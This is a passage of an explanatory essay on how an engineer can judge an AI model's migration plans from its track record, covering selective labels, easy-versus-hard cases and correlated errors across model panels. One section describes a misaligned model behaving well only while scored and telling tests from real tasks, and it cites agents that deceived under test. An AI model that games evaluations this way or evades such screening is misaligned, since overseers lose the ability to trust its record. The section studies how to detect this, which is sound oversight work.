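The next time they disagree about a similar migration, her credence in the model's plan should be 77%. She shouldn't use that figure as the model's accuracy in the two-option rule. The record consists entirely of cases in which she disagreed with the model, so the figure already takes her disagreement into account. If she applied the rule with 70% confidence in A, she would count her own opinion twice and get only 59% for B.

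For a single decision, only the 77% estimate matters. If a wrong choice of B loses four days and a right one gains one, she needs at least 80% to allow B, so she should block it. The width of the range shows how much she could still learn. If the model won 80 of 100 disagreements, the estimate would be 79% and the range about 71% to 87%. At 34 disagreements per hundred migrations, collecting that record would take almost 300 migrations.

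The estimate also averages over disagreements in which her confidence differed. Suppose the model won 11 of the 12 disagreements in which she was less than 80% confident, but only 5 of the 8 in which she was more confident. The estimates would be 86% and 60%, and the range for the second group would run from 30% to 86%. If she is nearly certain of A, she can learn little from a record this short about whether to give way.

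Luck affects the score too. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes also depend on things the decision-maker couldn't control. A network failure could ruin a plan that was the better bet. If luck reversed the result in 10% of migrations, a model that picked the better bet 80% of the time would win only 74% of the time.

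### Results the overseer never sees

If the engineer blocks plan B, she won't find out how it would have gone. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions. When a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released, so the results cover only the people whom judges released.

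Those cases can be very different from the missing ones. Suppose the engineer allows B when she is 60% confident in A, but blocks it when she is 95% confident. A model with 90% accuracy and separate evidence would be right in 86% of the disagreements she allows and 32% of those she blocks. Her record would show a win rate of 86% for the model and omit the cases where she had most reason to resist. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the decision-maker may have acted on information missing from the record. The engineer should therefore write down why she blocked a plan.

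She can at least work out how much the missing results could matter. If she allowed B in 12 of 20 disagreements and it proved better in 10, the model's choice could have been better in 10 to 18 of the 20. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, uses experts' estimates for patients whose outcome nobody could observe. The engineer's colleagues could similarly estimate how the eight blocked plans would have turned out, but they may make the same mistakes she does.

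A better solution is to run both plans on copies of the database. If that is too expensive and either plan would be safe, she can toss a coin to decide which one to run. She still sees only one result per migration, but over many migrations she can compare the average result of the model's plans with that of her own.

### Easy cases and hard ones

The engineer can risk deciding by coin toss only when the database is small, so her record will mostly cover small databases. A model that does well on those may do worse on the company's largest system.

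Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found this kind of gap between questions that are easy to score and questions that are not. They gave 15 models 1,042 questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 for the factual correctness of its written answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the second result is less reassuring. Models that did better on multiple choice also tended to write more accurate answers. So a record on easy cases may help the engineer choose between two models but not judge how far to trust either one on hard cases.

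Her sense of what is hard may also mislead her. The researchers had classed questions about which judge decided a case as simple, but the models did worse on these than on any other questions with short written answers, with an average score of 0.24. The models scored 0.51 on explaining the difference between two legal concepts.

### Good behaviour while someone is keeping score

A misaligned model has a reason to choose well as long as bad choices would make the overseer trust it less. If it behaves exactly like an aligned model whenever someone is scoring it, the record is equally likely whether the model is aligned or misaligned. An engineer who starts with a 5% credence that the model is misaligned should still be at 5% after 20 good results, or after 2,000. If a misaligned model would reveal itself in 5% of scored cases, 20 good results would lower her credence to just under 2%.

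Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study whether disguising the tests would help. In their theoretical model, a test is useless if the AI can tell it from the real task. If the AI can't tell, and can't remember earlier tests, a misaligned AI must risk either being caught misbehaving in a test or passing up a real chance to misbehave. The overseer can then screen out misaligned AIs almost perfectly by running enough tests. This still works in the model if the AI gets imperfect clues about whether the task is real.

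*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) stresses that much depends on the AI being unable to tell a simulation from the real world. The engineer could rerun old migrations on copies, but a capable model might notice that the dates are old or that no customers are connected.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. *Trilemma* (2026) tested how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, and some agents suspected they were being tested. For the two agents whose deception the researchers compared, suspicion made no difference to whether they deceived others. But that result doesn't show how a model would behave if it had an aim of its own to hide from its testers.

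### When several models agree

The engineer could ask several models instead of waiting for one model's record to grow. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) gives a reason to expect this to help. If each adviser is right more often than not and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of advisers grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what someone consulting such a panel would see. They use mathematics and simulation, and don't test real AI models.

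If the advisers are equally accurate and independent, the strength of their vote depends only on the margin. Each vote in B's lead multiplies the odds in B's favour by p/(1 − p), where p is now an adviser's accuracy. For someone who starts out undecided, an 8–6 vote among advisers who are right 70% of the time makes the majority's answer 84% likely to be right, the same as a 2–0 vote would.

Disagreement is normal even on a very good panel, so the engineer shouldn't assume that a divided panel has failed. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61%. If each is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to have at least two advisers on each side than to have a correct majority. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with six at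 60%.

The overseer should worry more if the three models rarely disagree. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would agree in 73% of migrations. If they agree in 95%, the migrations may be unusually easy for them, or the models may be making the same mistakes.

The next table uses invented figures to show how much shared mistakes matter. The engineer starts with a 30% credence in B, and each model is right 90% of the time. In the last column, something misleads all the models at once in 6% of migrations, and their other mistakes are independent.

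| Models that all pick B | Credence in B if errors are independent | Credence in B if they share some errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 85% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 81% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 74% |

When models can share errors, unanimous agreement among 20 of them is weaker evidence than one model's answer. At least one of the 20 would usually make a mistake of its own, so when they all agree, a shared error becomes more likely. Sasahara and colleagues mention related work that calls this the "paradox of unanimity".

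Unanimity can mislead on real panels too. On the main test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, unanimous panels were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The paper estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.39, so the paper's nine models were worth only about two votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above about 2.6 votes. Using only one model from each company didn't help.

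On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

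Agreement between models is much better evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers and the models don't share a misconception. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve problems without seeing one another's work. When all four gave the same answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on competition maths problems, 76.9% on graduate-level science questions and 70.2% on a broad multiple-choice test. The models' wrong answers in maths tended to differ, but in science the models sometimes made the same mistaken assumption, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

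With only two plans, models that choose wrongly all choose the same one. The engineer can therefore learn more from several models by asking a question they are less likely to get wrong in the same way, such as how many hours the copy will take or which fact decides the choice. If three models separately answer that the deciding fact is the billing job at two in the morning, that is better evidence than three votes for B, and she can check it.

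She can also score the panel as a single adviser. If three models unanimously oppose her ten times and are right nine times, the formula she used for one model gives 10/12, or 83%. She doesn't need to know how much their errors overlap, because any shared mistakes in those ten cases have lowered the score.
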